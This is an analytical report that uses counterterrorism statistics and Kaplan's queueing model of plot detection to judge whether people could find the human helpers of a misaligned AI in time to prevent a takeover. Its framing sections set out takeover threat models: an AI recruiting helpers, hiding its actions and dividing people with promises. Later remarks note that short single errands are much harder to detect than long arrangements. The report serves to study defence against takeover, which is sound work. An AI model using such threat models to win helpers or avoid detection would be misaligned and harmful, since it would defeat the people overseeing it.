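# Counterterrorism evidence on finding small clandestine networks and lone actors, and what it implies for human helpers of a hostile AI

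## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Counterterrorism is the work of finding and stopping people who plan political violence in secret. Governments have done it since at least the anarchist attacks of the 1880s, and much of the work now concerns groups of two or three people, or one person acting alone. Researchers have recorded who planned what, who got caught, at what stage, and whose mistake or tip led to their capture.

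That record bears on whether people could find the human helpers of a misaligned AI in time to prevent a takeover. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Some researchers worry about such systems, and the outcome they fear most is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Even if nearly everyone opposed a misaligned AI, a few people would probably still help it, out of conviction, for money or under threat.

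### Why a hostile AI might need people

An AI system runs on hardware that humans own and can switch off, in buildings that humans can enter. To get out of that position, it would need property, equipment and physical work. Until robots can do all of the work, the obvious way to get these things is through people.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, makes a similar point from a sceptical position. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to assess whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his article in Scientific American, lists four things the AI would need to do. It would have to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that do the damage, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going once there were no humans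 left to support it. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Extinction is harder to achieve than takeover, so a takeover might not require all four, but it probably would require persuading humans to help while hiding the AI's actions.

Some people might help a hostile AI without being asked. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a paper for the British government's AI summit. In one scenario from the paper, terrorists or "AI sympathizers" deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself, and it then breaks free of its controls.

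The case for solidarity as a safeguard is that if the AI needs people's labour, they can refuse to provide it. A threat to everyone gives everyone a reason to refuse together, but it also gives the AI a reason to divide them, for instance by promising some of them better treatment afterwards. If people understand this and stay united, the AI doesn't get the labour it needs.

Almost everyone could refuse to help a hostile AI and it would still have many potential helpers. If one person in a million were willing, that would be 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Someone would still have to find them, or at least the ones in a position to do serious harm.

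The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI already in control could get what it wanted from a tiny part of the population, possibly by giving a bogus reason. If that is right, searching for helpers is useful mainly before humans lose control. In this report, a human helper is a person who knowingly assists a misaligned AI against other humans. This excludes people who are deceived, such as someone who fills an order without knowing who placed it, and who therefore has no guilty secret for an investigator to uncover.

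Nobody has a record of hunting for an AI's accomplices. Terrorism is the closest well-documented case, because the plotters are few, they hide, and both the state and most of the public want to find them. The numbers are still small: the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency, Europol, lists 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks that ten countries reported for 2025. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks.

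Terrorists are a far from perfect comparison for an AI's human helpers, because terrorists generally want an audience eventually and a helper might never want one. Spies and wartime agents are therefore a useful second comparison. After presenting the evidence, we assess how far each comparison holds for AI.

### The terms

A lone actor plans and carries out an attack alone, though often with social or online ties to others who share the cause. A cell is a small group, usually of two to ten people, that plans together in secret. A clandestine network is a set of people or cells who hide both their purpose and their links to one another. It may well have a leader who sends money or orders. In leaderless resistance, individuals and cells share a cause but take no orders and have no contact with a centre. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais, 2015), a review of more than fifty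 publications, links the idea on the political right to the writings of Ulius Amoss and Louis Beam.

Detection means learning that a plot or plotter exists, and disruption means stopping them, by arrest or other means. A long time can pass between the two, sometimes because the police choose to wait. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The researchers could tell at what stage 114 of them came to light, and 61 of those did so at the earliest stage, when the plotters first communicated what they intended.

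Only 13 of those 61 ended there. Another 21 continued until the plotters tried to acquire the means, 1 until they trained, 14 until they had laid out a plan, and 12 up to the final act. In most of those last 12, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to collect or use them. So a plot can reach its last step with the police watching the whole way, and a table that records only where plots ended would make the detection look very late.

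A completed plot ends in an attack. A failed plot breaks down through the plotters' own error, though START also counts a change of mind as failure. A foiled plot is stopped by other people, such as police, relatives or passers-by. The foil rate is the share of all recorded plots that are foiled.

START and Europol apply these categories differently, so their foil rates can't be compared directly. START can give one plot several labels, while Europol puts each attack in one category. Of the 121 American plots in START's data, fifteen succeeded outright, seven were partly successful and partly foiled, and two combined success, failure and foiling. START's researchers also distinguish "completed" plots, in which the plotters carried out the last step, from "successful" ones, in which the planned violence happened. If a planted bomb never goes off, the plot is completed but not successful. *Countering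 Terrorism* (2016), a book based partly on an original dataset of failed and foiled plots, acknowledges that success and failure in terrorism are often hard to tell apart.

### How alone is a lone actor?

In December 2016 Anis Amri drove a truck into a Christmas market on Breitscheidplatz in Berlin. He was the only attacker. *Christchurch*, an article by the German broadcaster DW, reports that he had been in online contact with members of the Islamic State group (IS, or ISIS) immediately before the attack, though he was initially presumed to have had no one behind him. Amri was a lone actor if the term means someone who attacks alone, but not if it also requires having no contact with a group.

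Two thirds of the American plots that START examined were the work of one person each, but only 14 per cent of the plots involved a true "lone wolf". The researchers defined this as someone with no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators or people he took to be fellow believers.

Some scholars would drop the label. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2019) reports from three years of research that online and offline ties to radical circles were critical to how lone actors acquired and kept the motive and capability for violence. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Re-examining the lone actor terrorist* adds that attackers whom the authorities first called lone often turn out to have had ties to other terrorists or to support networks, and that the assumed isolation is absent more often than not.

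Officials may have their own reasons for liking the word. Foreign Affairs (2016) suggested that people think somebody should have prevented an attack by a network, but accept that a lone attacker is hard to spot. This is a guess about motives, but it is still a reason to treat the first official description of an attack with some caution.

The sceptics are right about the ties, and I think few would now dispute it, but some ties are more useful to an investigator than others.

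Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, shows the difference. Pantucci and colleagues say he conceived, planned and carried out the attack alone. According to an analysis from ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, he was perhaps alone in the practical preparation but drew inspiration and legitimation from far-right and anti-Islam forums and blogs. Those forums help to explain his attack, but they would have been much less useful for finding him beforehand, since plenty of other people read them and attacked nobody. Contact with a known IS member, as in Amri's case, is a far narrower lead.

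Membership is also distinct from belonging to a milieu, since a person can belong to a milieu without ever joining anything that an informant could infiltrate. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016), the analysis paper that followed the literature review of the same name, covers 120 European cases from 2000 to 2014. About two thirds of the perpetrators had never been active in an extremist group.

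"Lone" is a matter of degree, so research teams define it differently. The review by Pantucci and colleagues describes a range of definitions. Denmark's security service allows no contact with terror groups, "not even historically". The sociologist Ramón Spaaij requires only that the person operate individually, belong to no organised group and take no outside command. Jessica Stern's definition includes small groups that act on a terrorist ideology without belonging to an established organisation. Some researchers count pairs as lone actors, some also count trios, and others count only individuals.

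Ellis and colleagues count up to three people acting together as lone actors, provided that nobody else directed the decision or directly supported the attack. They require positive evidence for every criterion, so they exclude a case if the number of perpetrators is in doubt. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (2021) also includes pairs and trios, so some of its "lone actors" are what this report calls cells. (Leakage is anything a plotter says or does beforehand that reveals the intention to attack to someone else.) Its researchers excluded three men who believed they were taking orders from ISIS officials but were actually talking to undercover FBI agents. The researchers judged that this belief would have given the men the mindset of people under command.

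A helper who took instructions from an AI system would fail most of these tests for a lone actor, even if no other human knew about the arrangement. The helper would be closer to what the literature calls a "solo terrorist", who attacks alone but on somebody's orders.

### Where the evidence comes from

Official counts have the widest coverage within their territory because governments supply the figures, but governments classify and report attacks differently. Europol follows the classification that each member state uses under its own law. Some states treated certain incidents linked to the Com, a loose online network that promotes extreme violence, as terrorism, while other violent acts from the same milieu may have been recorded as ordinary crime. Late reporting can also distort annual totals. The table for 2023 shows 70 separatist attacks, all from France, but a footnote explains that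 France had submitted figures for three years at once: 4 attacks from 2021, 22 from 2022 and 44 from 2023. A reader who missed the footnote would wrongly conclude that separatist violence surged in 2023 and then fell sharply.

Academic databases rely mostly on news reports. The largest is the Global Terrorism Database, with more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Under START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an attack is included only if the attackers were "out the door", meaning on their way to carry it out. Planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies don't qualify. This rule is sensible for studying attacks but bad for studying detection, because it excludes the plots that police caught early. Ellis and colleagues looked for cases in this database first, then searched the internet in local languages and checked with country experts, which presumably recovered some of the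 missing plots.

Other researchers collect plots directly. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (Nesser, 2024) describes nearly two decades of work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment recording both foiled plots and launched attacks. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* reports that common research designs can produce different findings depending on whether the data include foiled plots. But the facts of a foiled plot are harder to establish than those of an attack. The chronology in *Islamist Terrorism in Europe* (2015) keeps vague cases in a separate category, since some plots that first looked insignificant turned out to matter once more information emerged. The chronology changes as trials reveal new facts, and published statistics rarely match it exactly.

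Court records give more detail on fewer cases. The leakage study started with the files of 191 people whom American prosecutors had charged over IS-related activity and ended with 31. Such files can show what a plotter said, to whom, and when an undercover agent entered the conversation. But everyone in the sample had been convicted, so it excludes attackers who died at the scene and plotters who were never caught.

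Closed police and intelligence files contain much that public sources lack, including tips that led nowhere, suspects whom officers cleared, and plots that ended with a warning instead of a trial. START acknowledges that its public sources may omit information that only the agencies have, and Ellis and colleagues say public sources may also miss plots that the authorities disrupted early or the plotters abandoned. The closed files would be the best evidence for measuring detection, but few outsiders can read them, and other researchers usually cannot check the work of those who do.

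Official inquiries open some of those files, one case at a time, normally after an attack has succeeded. An inquiry with access to documents and officers can establish what a service knew about the attacker, and when, in more detail than any dataset offers. It can establish much less about how common the same warning signs were among people who never attacked anyone.

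## How often are plots stopped before an attack?

Inquiries examine one attack at a time, so to learn how often the authorities stop plots, researchers have to count plots, including those that came to nothing. Jihadist plots have the best records, and the counts suggest that roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the recorded ones are stopped, in both Europe and the United States. The figure is close to zero for small left-wing and anarchist attacks on property in Europe. Neither figure includes unrecorded plots.

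### Europe

Europol's figures for 2025 list 45 attacks. The attackers completed 22, another 3 failed, and the authorities foiled 20, or 44 per cent. For 2024, Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 attacks, of which the attackers completed 34, another 5 failed, and the authorities foiled 19, or 33 per cent. The breakdown by ideology for 2025 suggests that the higher rate probably doesn't mean European services got much better at foiling attacks within a year.

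| Attacks in the EU, 2025 | Completed | Failed | Foiled | Total | Foil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 9 | 0 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Right-wing | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Other or not specified | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| All | 22 | 3 | 20 | 45 | 44% |
| All except left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 2 | 20 | 33 | 61% |

The authorities foiled none of the 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks. Excluding these attacks reduces the total from 45 to 33, while the number foiled stays at 20, so the foil rate rises from 44 to 61 per cent.

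Eleven of the 12 took place in Italy. They hurt nobody, and the targets were mostly buildings or vehicles. In December, for example, two masked people set fire to three private cars at a barracks of Italy's financial police in Rome. In a foil rate, this counts as one completed attack, the same as the attack in Munich in February, when a man drove his car into a crowd, killing two people and injuring 57. Small attacks on property also tend to enter the record only after they have happened, perhaps because they need so little preparation, and this lowers the foil rate.

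Europol's figures for 2023 to 2025 show the same split. The EU recorded 65 left-wing and anarchist attacks, of which the authorities foiled one and 13 failed through the attackers' own errors. The authorities foiled 42 of 62 jihadist attacks (68 per cent) and 6 of 8 right-wing ones.

The pooled foil rate rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 33 per cent in 2024 and 44 per cent in 2025, but nearly all of the rise came from a change in the mix of attacks. The 2023 total includes the 70 French separatist attacks, and the 2025 table contains none. Left-wing and anarchist attacks fell from 32 to 12. Among jihadist attacks alone, the foil rate showed no clear trend, at 64 per cent in 2023, 75 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025.

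National differences are harder to explain. France and Austria accounted for 17 of the 20 foiled attacks in 2025. Germany reported four attacks, all completed. Spain arrested 100 people for jihadist offences, more than any other member state, but reported no foiled attacks of any kind. France arrested 64 and reported eight foiled jihadist attacks.

Austria's foil rate of six plots in seven and Germany's of zero are not reliable measures of how often police stop plots, because Europol does not define a foiled attack and relies on what each country reports. In April 2025 German police arrested a 29-year-old man on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence, and Germany evidently did not report this as a foiled attack. Across the EU, police made at least 66 arrests that year for planning or preparing attacks. Several suspects can belong to the same plot, so 66 arrests could fit with 20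 foiled attacks, but the published figures do not show how each country decided which arrests counted as foiled attacks. With totals this small, classifying a few cases differently could change a foil rate by ten percentage points.

The rate that applies to an AI's human helpers depends on what they would be doing. If they were preparing to kill many people, the jihadist rate is the better guide. If the AI needed a series of small acts of sabotage that hurt no one, the left-wing and anarchist rate is probably closer, and it is much lower.

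### Britain

For Britain, which is outside the EU, the usual figure comes from MI5, the domestic security service. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020 and intervened in "many hundreds of developing threats". That total seems to be the latest available. Counter Terrorism Policing, the national police network, still gave 19 on its website after April 2026, and Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*, which covers McCallum's October 2026 speech, has no newer figure.

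"Late-stage" has no published definition that an outsider could apply. HSToday's *Terror Police Reveal They Stopped 19 'Late-Stage' UK Attack Plots* reports that Laurence Taylor, the head of counter-terrorism policing, called the 19 interventions "goal-line saves", so these plots had presumably come close to an attack. A plot that officers stopped much earlier would more likely be counted among the hundreds of developing threats.

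An older MI5 total allows a rough comparison over time. The BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5* reported in October 2024 that the authorities had foiled 43 late-stage plots since 2017. At most 19 of those date from 2020 or later, so at least 24 date from 2017 to 2019. That is at least eight a year in that period, compared with about three a year since.

Fewer people may be plotting attacks, or officers may now be intervening sooner, so fewer plots reach a late stage. McCallum described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations in 2025. That fits earlier intervention somewhat better than a fall in plotting, though investigations can increase for other reasons.

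Calculating a foil rate from MI5's count requires the number of completed attacks in the same years, which McCallum did not give with his figure of 19. Both numbers are available for a shorter period. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, reports eight disrupted late-stage plots and three completed attacks between July 2021 and November 2022. That is a foil rate of 73 per cent (eight out of 11), not far from the European figure for jihadist plots.

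From 2020 to October 2025, at most 83 per cent of plots were stopped. That figure sets 19 stopped plots against at least four completed attacks, which are those three and the one on a Manchester synagogue shortly before McCallum's speech. Any other attacks in those years would lower the rate.

If the "many hundreds" of developing threats meant only 300, counting them would raise the share of plots stopped from 83 per cent to 99 per cent (319 of 323). Some of those 300 would never have led to an attack even without intervention, so 99 per cent is far too high. But 83 per cent leaves out every plot that officers ended early, arguably their best work. A foil rate depends on how far a plot must get before anyone counts it, and MI5 and Europol almost certainly use different thresholds.

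National counts also miss some cooperation between countries. Anadolu Agency reports that, according to McCallum in 2026, MI5's investigation of a 13-year-old right-wing extremist in Britain produced information that enabled a foreign partner to prevent a lethal attack. The attack would have taken place in the partner's country, so a count by location would include it in that country's total.

### The United States

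START's main result is that intervention wholly or partly foiled 99 of its 121 American jihadist plots (82 per cent). Because START can give one plot several labels, this figure can be broken down further. In nine of the 99 plots, some of the planned violence still happened. In the other 90, or 74 per cent of all the plots, somebody intervened and none of the planned violence happened. Of the remaining 31 plots, 25 had at least some success, including those nine, and six failed purely through the plotters' own doing.

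The American foil rate is 82 or 74 per cent, depending on whether a partly successful attack can count as foiled. Both figures are higher than the European rate of 68 per cent for jihadist attacks, but I don't think the difference means much. START's data include many sting operations, and a plot that undercover officers help along is very likely to be foiled.

The researchers could establish when 114 of the plots came to light. Of these, 30 surfaced only when the plotters were already carrying them out, though not all succeeded. So in about a quarter of cases, the authorities seem not to have known of the plot in time to stop it earlier.

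*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) uses a much broader dataset, PIRUS-Plots, which covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. The crimes come from every part of the political spectrum and range from fraud and property damage to "mass casualty plots", defined as plots to kill or injure four or more people. The researchers linked each crime to existing data on nearly 2,000 American extremists and their social networks.

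They also included people who made vague threats but never took a step towards carrying them out, a comparison group that most terrorism research lacks. Research that covers only successful attackers cannot show how they differ from people who failed or never tried.

About 70 per cent of the plots failed. Jensen and colleagues seem to count every plot that did not succeed as a failure, including those the police foiled, so this is not a foil rate of the kind that can be calculated from Europol's figures. It is also unclear from their summary whether the 70 per cent includes the vague threats. If it does, it overstates how often serious attempts fail.

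The share of plots that succeeded fell from 48.4 per cent in the 1990s to 25.4 per cent in the most recent decade. This may well reflect better police work, but pooled rates can mislead, as the European figures show. Mass casualty plots have become the most common type in the American data, and if they fail more often than vandalism does, the overall success rate would have fallen even with no change in policing. Old foiled plots may also be harder to find in the archives than old attacks, which would make the 1990s success rate look higher than it was.

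Jensen and colleagues then modelled which plots succeed. Plots were more than 90 per cent less likely to succeed when an informant was present or a bystander gave a tip, and close to ten times more likely to succeed when the perpetrator had obtained a weapon. Neither figure cleanly measures cause, because the police have already found any plot that has an informant in it, and a plotter who has obtained a weapon has already got past the stages at which many others are arrested or give up.

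### Lone actors, pairs and groups

A lone actor has no accomplice who might talk, but he also has nobody to help him, lend him money or tell him his plan is bad. It isn't obvious whether the secrecy or the lack of help matters more.

The most direct comparison comes from England and Wales, where Jonathan Kenyon, of the prison and probation service, and colleagues studied specialist risk-assessment files on people convicted of extremist offences. A university press release, *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (2024), gives the main results. The sample contained 44 lone actors, 20 people who had acted in pairs and 79 in groups. Thirty per cent of the lone actors had completed their plan, compared with 40 per cent of those in pairs and 41 per cent of those in groups. The police and security services had thwarted most of the plots in all three categories.

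Lone actors are the least effective on these figures, but with a sample of this size, chance alone could easily have produced the gap. The percentages correspond to about 13 of the 44 lone actors and 32 of the 79 group members. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from groups doing 6 percentage points worse than lone actors to 28 points better.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 79 group members as separate cases, although people in the same plot usually share its outcome. If one group of eight carries out an attack and the police stop two groups of four, half of the 16 people have completed their plan, but only one of the three plots has succeeded. The 41 per cent is a share of people, so a few large, successful groups could account for much of it.

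Another limit of a sample of convicted people is that everyone in it was caught, so it cannot show how likely a plotter is to get caught. Kenyon and colleagues could still describe how the convicted people differed from one another, and their access to closed files let them do so in more detail than outsiders normally can.

Like the leakage study, it leaves out attackers who died during the attack, nearly all of whom had completed at least part of their plan. If lone attackers die this way more often than group members do, the lone actors' 30 per cent completion rate is too low. Adding just eight dead lone attackers and no dead group members would raise it to about 40 per cent and close the gap with groups. The study also leaves out plotters whom the police stopped without getting a conviction, and including them would lower the completion rates. The published results don't show which omission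 is larger, or whether the omissions affect lone actors and groups equally.

START's American data suggest the opposite. Of the plots by "lone wolves" or possible lone wolves, 63.2 per cent had some success, and the researchers concluded that such people were more likely to succeed than teams. The percentage matches 12 plots out of 19. If those are the right counts, only 13 of the other 102 plots (13 per cent) had some success, a difference that would be very hard to attribute to chance.

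Much of it may come from START's strict definition, however, which excludes any plotter who met someone he took for a fellow believer. That rules out a man who plans an attack alone and then confides in an undercover officer posing as a sympathiser. Informants and surveillance account for most of the foiled American plots, so the definition leaves out many of the solitary plotters whom the police caught.

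The success rate is very different if every plot involving one person is counted as a lone-actor plot. Two thirds of START's plots, about 81, involved one person. Only 25 plots in the whole dataset had any success, so the success rate for one-person plots would be at most 31 per cent, if one person was behind all 25. It would be at least 15 per cent, if the 12 lone-wolf successes were the only ones. Britain's 30 per cent for lone actors falls just inside that range, though it measures completed plans rather than any success. The two studies may differ mainly in how they define acting alone.

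The strict definition is perhaps more informative for an AI's human helpers. A helper whose only accomplice was an AI system would resemble START's lone wolves in that no other human could report what they had discussed. If the 63 per cent is even roughly right for such people, they are much harder to stop than the average plotter. But that figure comes from about 19 cases, all jihadist and all in one country.

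PIRUS-Plots gives some support to the British result. Jensen and colleagues found that plots succeeded more often when the perpetrators had denser networks, meaning that more of the people around them also knew one another. Density doesn't measure how many people took part, so someone who attacks alone may still belong to a close circle of extremists. They also found that lone offenders were more than twice as likely as others to turn to mass casualty crimes. A lone actor could therefore be less likely to succeed than a well-connected group and still be more dangerous than the average extremist.

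Lone actors carried out all nine of the jihadist attacks that succeeded in Europe in 2025. This is not enough to support START, because Europol does not say how many of the 15 foiled jihadist plots were also the work of one person. If 12 were, lone actors completed 9 of their 21 plots, or 43 per cent. If three were, they completed 9 of 12, or 75 per cent. Europol says that lone actors or small, self-initiated cells were behind most attacks and plots, which is consistent with both possibilities.

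Weapon choice complicates all of these comparisons. Eight of the nine European attackers used knives and the ninth used his car. In START's data, bombings are more prominent among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones, and Jensen and colleagues found that plots that relied on hard-to-obtain weapons succeeded much less often. Lone actors may complete more of their attacks in some datasets because they attempt simpler ones. To separate the effect of acting alone from the effect of attempting a simpler attack, researchers would have to compare individuals and groups who planned the same kind of attack, and none of the published counts do that.

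## How many plots do the counts miss?

A foil rate is the share of recorded plots that were foiled, while a detection probability is the chance that someone will discover a plot once it has begun. Calculating that probability requires the total number of plots begun, which nobody knows. Some plotters give up without telling anyone, some make mistakes that nobody notices, and security services sometimes stop a plot without disclosing it.

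Visible attacks are the easiest part to count, but researchers can't reliably estimate the rest from them because the share of plots that security services stop varies. In a keynote published by the University of Oslo, Petter Nesser reported that Britain had foiled 74 per cent of its jihadist plots and France 41 per cent, while a study of Jordan put the figure there at nearly 85 per cent. Ten attacks would imply about 17 plots at the French rate, 38 at the British and 67 at the Jordanian. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* reports that researchers can't correct for these differences by allowing for the capability of each state's security services.

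Recording foiled plots directly is better. Nesser found that a count of launched attacks alone would miss 58.2 per cent of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. But even his dataset can include only plots that somebody discovered and made public.

### Which way does each omission push the figure?

Suppose the records show 100 plots, of which the authorities foiled 70 and the plotters completed 30, giving a foil rate of 70 per cent. If another 50 plotters gave up unnoticed, the authorities stopped 70 plots out of 150, or 47 per cent. If instead the authorities secretly stopped another 50, they stopped 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent. With 50 of each, the true figure would be 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. Unnoticed abandoned plots make the foil rate too high as a measure of detection, and secret successes make it too low.

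Abandoned plots matter less for counting the attacks that authorities prevented, since a plotter who gave up was not going to attack anyone. But some of the plotters whom police arrested would also have given up. If 20 of the 70 would have, the authorities prevented 50 of 80 possible attacks, or 63 per cent.

The counts also depend on the rules for including a plot. Nesser excludes vague cases, which keeps idle talk out of the data but probably also removes some real plots that police ended before there was much evidence to find. Leaving out those foiled plots would lower the measured foil rate.

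Exaggerated plots have the opposite effect. In the University of Oslo keynote, Nesser warned that states can have an interest in manipulating information to justify their countermeasures, though he thought this probably wasn't a huge problem in democracies. Sting operations are a more common difficulty, and START's American data include many of them. Civil liberties groups have suggested that people who plan attacks with informants may be essentially different from other terrorists, and *American Jihadi Terrorism* takes this dispute as its starting point. A plot that would never have existed without the informant adds one to both the foiled plots and the total, so it raises the foil rate without making anyone safer.

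Terrorism data seldom miss completed plots, because people usually notice an attack. The exceptions are attacks that investigators mistake for accidents or ordinary crimes. For the human helpers of a misaligned AI, however, uncounted completed plots could easily be the largest gap in the data. A helper who secretly did what the AI wanted might leave nothing to record, so the recorded foil rate could be close to 100 per cent even if most helpers succeeded.

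### How many plots are under way at once?

Some plots are missing from the counts only because they haven't ended yet. Researchers can estimate how many there are from how often plots begin and how long they last. Kaplan (2012) did this for the decade after September 2001 in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*.

Edward Kaplan, a Yale operations researcher, began with a database of 1,054 federal terrorism prosecutions. Most of the jihadist cases had no link to a specific plot against the United States, and many were about material support, such as supplying money or services to a terrorist group. He found 26 plots to attack Americans and added nine from another study. Arrests ended 28 of these 35 plots, and the other seven ended in an attack or an attempted one.

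Court papers rarely show the day a plot began, so Kaplan looked for the earliest likely start date and the latest possible one. For the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, he used the day in January 2006 when the men practised with firearms and the day in August when one of them scouted the base. Police made the arrests in May 2007, so the plot had lasted between 269 and 489 days. The bounds are sometimes much wider, as for a plot against a shopping mall in Ohio that could have lasted anywhere from 15 months to nearly four years.

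Kaplan could establish both dates for 30 of the 35 plots. He estimated a mean duration of 270 days, with a standard error of 41 days. Under the distribution he fitted, 95 per cent of plots last between 33 and 750 days.

To get from duration to the number of active plots, he used Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. The average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. A shop that ten customers enter each hour, each staying half an hour, has five customers in it on average. The 30 dated plots ended over 9.8 years, which is 3.06 a year, and 270 days is 0.74 of a year:

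3.06 plots a year × 0.74 years = 2.26 plots

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.42 to 3.6. Scaling the estimate up to include the five undated plots gives 2.64, so on average about three jihadist plots were in progress in the United States at any time. The number on a given day could be higher, and Kaplan's *Terror Queues* lecture slides give seven as a cautious upper limit.

This number is small, but it covers only plots that would end in an arrest, an attack or an attempt. Kaplan excludes plots that "fizzle out on their own". If there were two of those for every recorded plot, and each lasted three months, they would add nearly two to the average number of active plots. No public data show whether two is close to the right ratio.

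In the slides, Kaplan offers two interpretations of the low total, both consistent with the estimate. The threat may be too small to justify what the United States spends on counterterrorism, or that spending may be keeping the threat small.

### The terror queue

Kaplan had already modeled how undercover agents find plots. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan 2010) treats plots as customers in a queue and agents as the staff who serve them, except that the plots try to avoid being found. An "agent" can be an officer, an informant or a team of both.

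The model works as follows:

1. New plots begin at random, at a steady average rate.
2. Each plot needs some time to prepare. If nobody finds it in that time, it ends in a successful attack.
3. Available agents search for plots. The number they find rises with the number of agents searching and with the number of plots still hidden.
4. An agent who finds a plot infiltrates it and stops searching until the authorities break it up. Kaplan assumes that they always do so in time.
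5. The agent then goes back to searching.

In Kaplan's example, plotters start 100 plots a year and need an average of one year to prepare each one. With no agents, 100 plots would be hidden at any time, and all would succeed. The government then deploys 30 agents. The detection rate is 0.1 per year for each available agent, so one agent watching for one plot would take ten years on average to find it. Breaking up the plot then takes another three months.

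The system settles with about 15 agents busy, 15 searching and 40 plots undetected at any time. The 15 searching agents find 60 plots a year (0.1 × 15 × 40), and another 40 a year end in attacks, so the authorities stop 60 per cent.

No outsider can count the undetected plots, but a service can see how many of its own agents are busy. In this example, every two extra busy agents imply about one extra undetected plot. A service with good records could estimate all the quantities it needs from its logs and closed cases. Those records are secret, so Kaplan's examples had to be hypothetical.

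Kaplan's equations also give a simple rule for the odds of stopping a plot, meaning the number of plots stopped for each one that succeeds:

odds = detection rate × available agents × average preparation time

In the example, the odds of a plot being stopped are 0.1 × 15 × 1, or 1.5, which means three plots are stopped for every two that succeed, or 60 per cent. The odds are proportional to both the number of available agents and the preparation time.

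The percentage of plots stopped rises more slowly than the odds of stopping one. At 80 per cent, the authorities stop four plots for each one that succeeds. Doubling the number of available agents raises this to eight plots for each success, or 89 per cent. IIASA, a research institute in Austria where Kaplan presented the model, gives the same figures for doubling the number of FBI agents. Reaching 99 per cent would take about 25 times as many available agents as reaching 80 per cent.

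Shorter plots reduce the odds just as directly. In the model, if the average preparation time falls from nine months to one, odds of four to one become four to nine, and the authorities stop only 31 per cent of plots. Nobody has observed this rate in practice. The table applies the same calculation to other cases, all starting from 80 per cent at nine months.

| Average preparation time | Share stopped | Share stopped with twice as many available agents |
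|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 80% | 89% |
| Three months | 57% | 73% |
| One month | 31% | 47% |
| One week | 9% | 17% |

Kaplan's figure of 270 days covers a plot up to an arrest or an attack, whichever comes first. Preparation time in this model is how long the plot would take if nobody interfered, which is probably longer. The difference doesn't affect the 31 per cent figure, which depends only on the ninefold cut.

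However, the calculation holds the number of available agents fixed. When plots are short, agents find fewer of them, so more agents are free to search. In Kaplan's example, having 60 agents instead of 30 raises the share of plots stopped to 80 per cent. Cutting the preparation time to a ninth then lowers the share to 36 per cent, which is slightly better than the 31 per cent calculated with available agents fixed, but still less than half of 80.

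A human helper might need only a week to run a single errand, or years of hiding an arrangement with an AI. If the model is roughly right, the long arrangement is far easier to find than the errand.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Kaplan assumes every hidden plot has the same chance of detection, which is almost certainly wrong. In the University of Oslo keynote, Nesser cited a 2016 Norwegian study of European jihadists in which lone actors went undetected in 57 per cent of cases and groups in 26 per cent, so the odds of detecting a group were nearly four times those of detecting a lone actor. The Norwegian result agrees with START's American figures but not with the British study of convicted extremists.

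Extra agents are less useful than the model implies because some plotters are easier to detect than others. If four fifths of plotters talked so freely that the police always found them, and the other fifth never gave anything away, the police would foil 80 per cent of plots, and doubling the agents would not change that. Real plotters must fall somewhere between this case and Kaplan's, so doubling the available agents could be expected to raise the foil rate to 89 per cent at most.

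The basic model also leaves out false leads, which real agencies get in large numbers. Kaplan's slides cite a US government audit that found the FBI documented about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism. Eleven of Kaplan's 30 dated plots ended in that period, so the FBI documented roughly 10,000 potential threats for each one.

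Kaplan extended the model to let agents pursue fake plots, which may come from honest mistakes or from terrorists who spread false information. An agent on a false lead cannot tell that it is false or search for real plots until the case is over. This affects real plots in the same way as making every agent worse at detection.

Kaplan illustrated this with suicide bombings in Israel. Successful bombings averaged 19 a year from 2000 to 2007, according to official figures, and unpublished figures suggested that the authorities had stopped another 66 a year, or 77.6 per cent of the total. The number of undercover teams is secret, so he assumed 50. He also assumed that bombers needed three months to prepare and that only one in ten of the suspected plots the teams resolved was real. On those assumptions, about 37 of the 50 teams are chasing false leads at any time, four are inside real plots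 and nine are free to search.

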